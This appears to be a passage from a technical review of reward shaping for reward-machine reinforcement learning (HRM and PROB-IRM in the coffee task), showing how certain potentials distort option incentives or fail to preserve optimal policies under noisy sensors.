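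With shaping and the experiments' bonus of 1, reaching coffee in 4 steps is worth 0.973, and never reaching it is worth 0.9. Without shaping, the values are 0.729 and 0. Shaping therefore removes nine tenths of the option's incentive to find coffee, and with a bonus below 0.9, the option's best policy would be to avoid it. This would fit the group's finding that shaping could slightly help HRM with certain bonuses and starting values. A fair test would shape only the high-level policy's reward, or set the potential to 0 whenever an option ends.

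PROB-IRM uses a different kind of shaping that weights each machine state's potential by the agent's belief that the machine is in that state. In the coffee task with all sensors noisy, agents with shaping learned in far fewer episodes and ended with better policies, and the benefit grew with the noise. Parać and colleagues suggest that shaping also exposes wrong machines sooner, because it pushes the agent to act on them and so produces episodes that contradict them.

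However, their potentials are higher for success than for the stages before it, and minus infinity for failure, so the extra rewards don't cancel out and shaping isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. The infinite value also has to be replaced with a finite one in practice, because an agent with a noisy decoration sensor always gives failure some probability. If the replacement is a large penalty, the agent may take long detours around decorations it was unlikely to hit.
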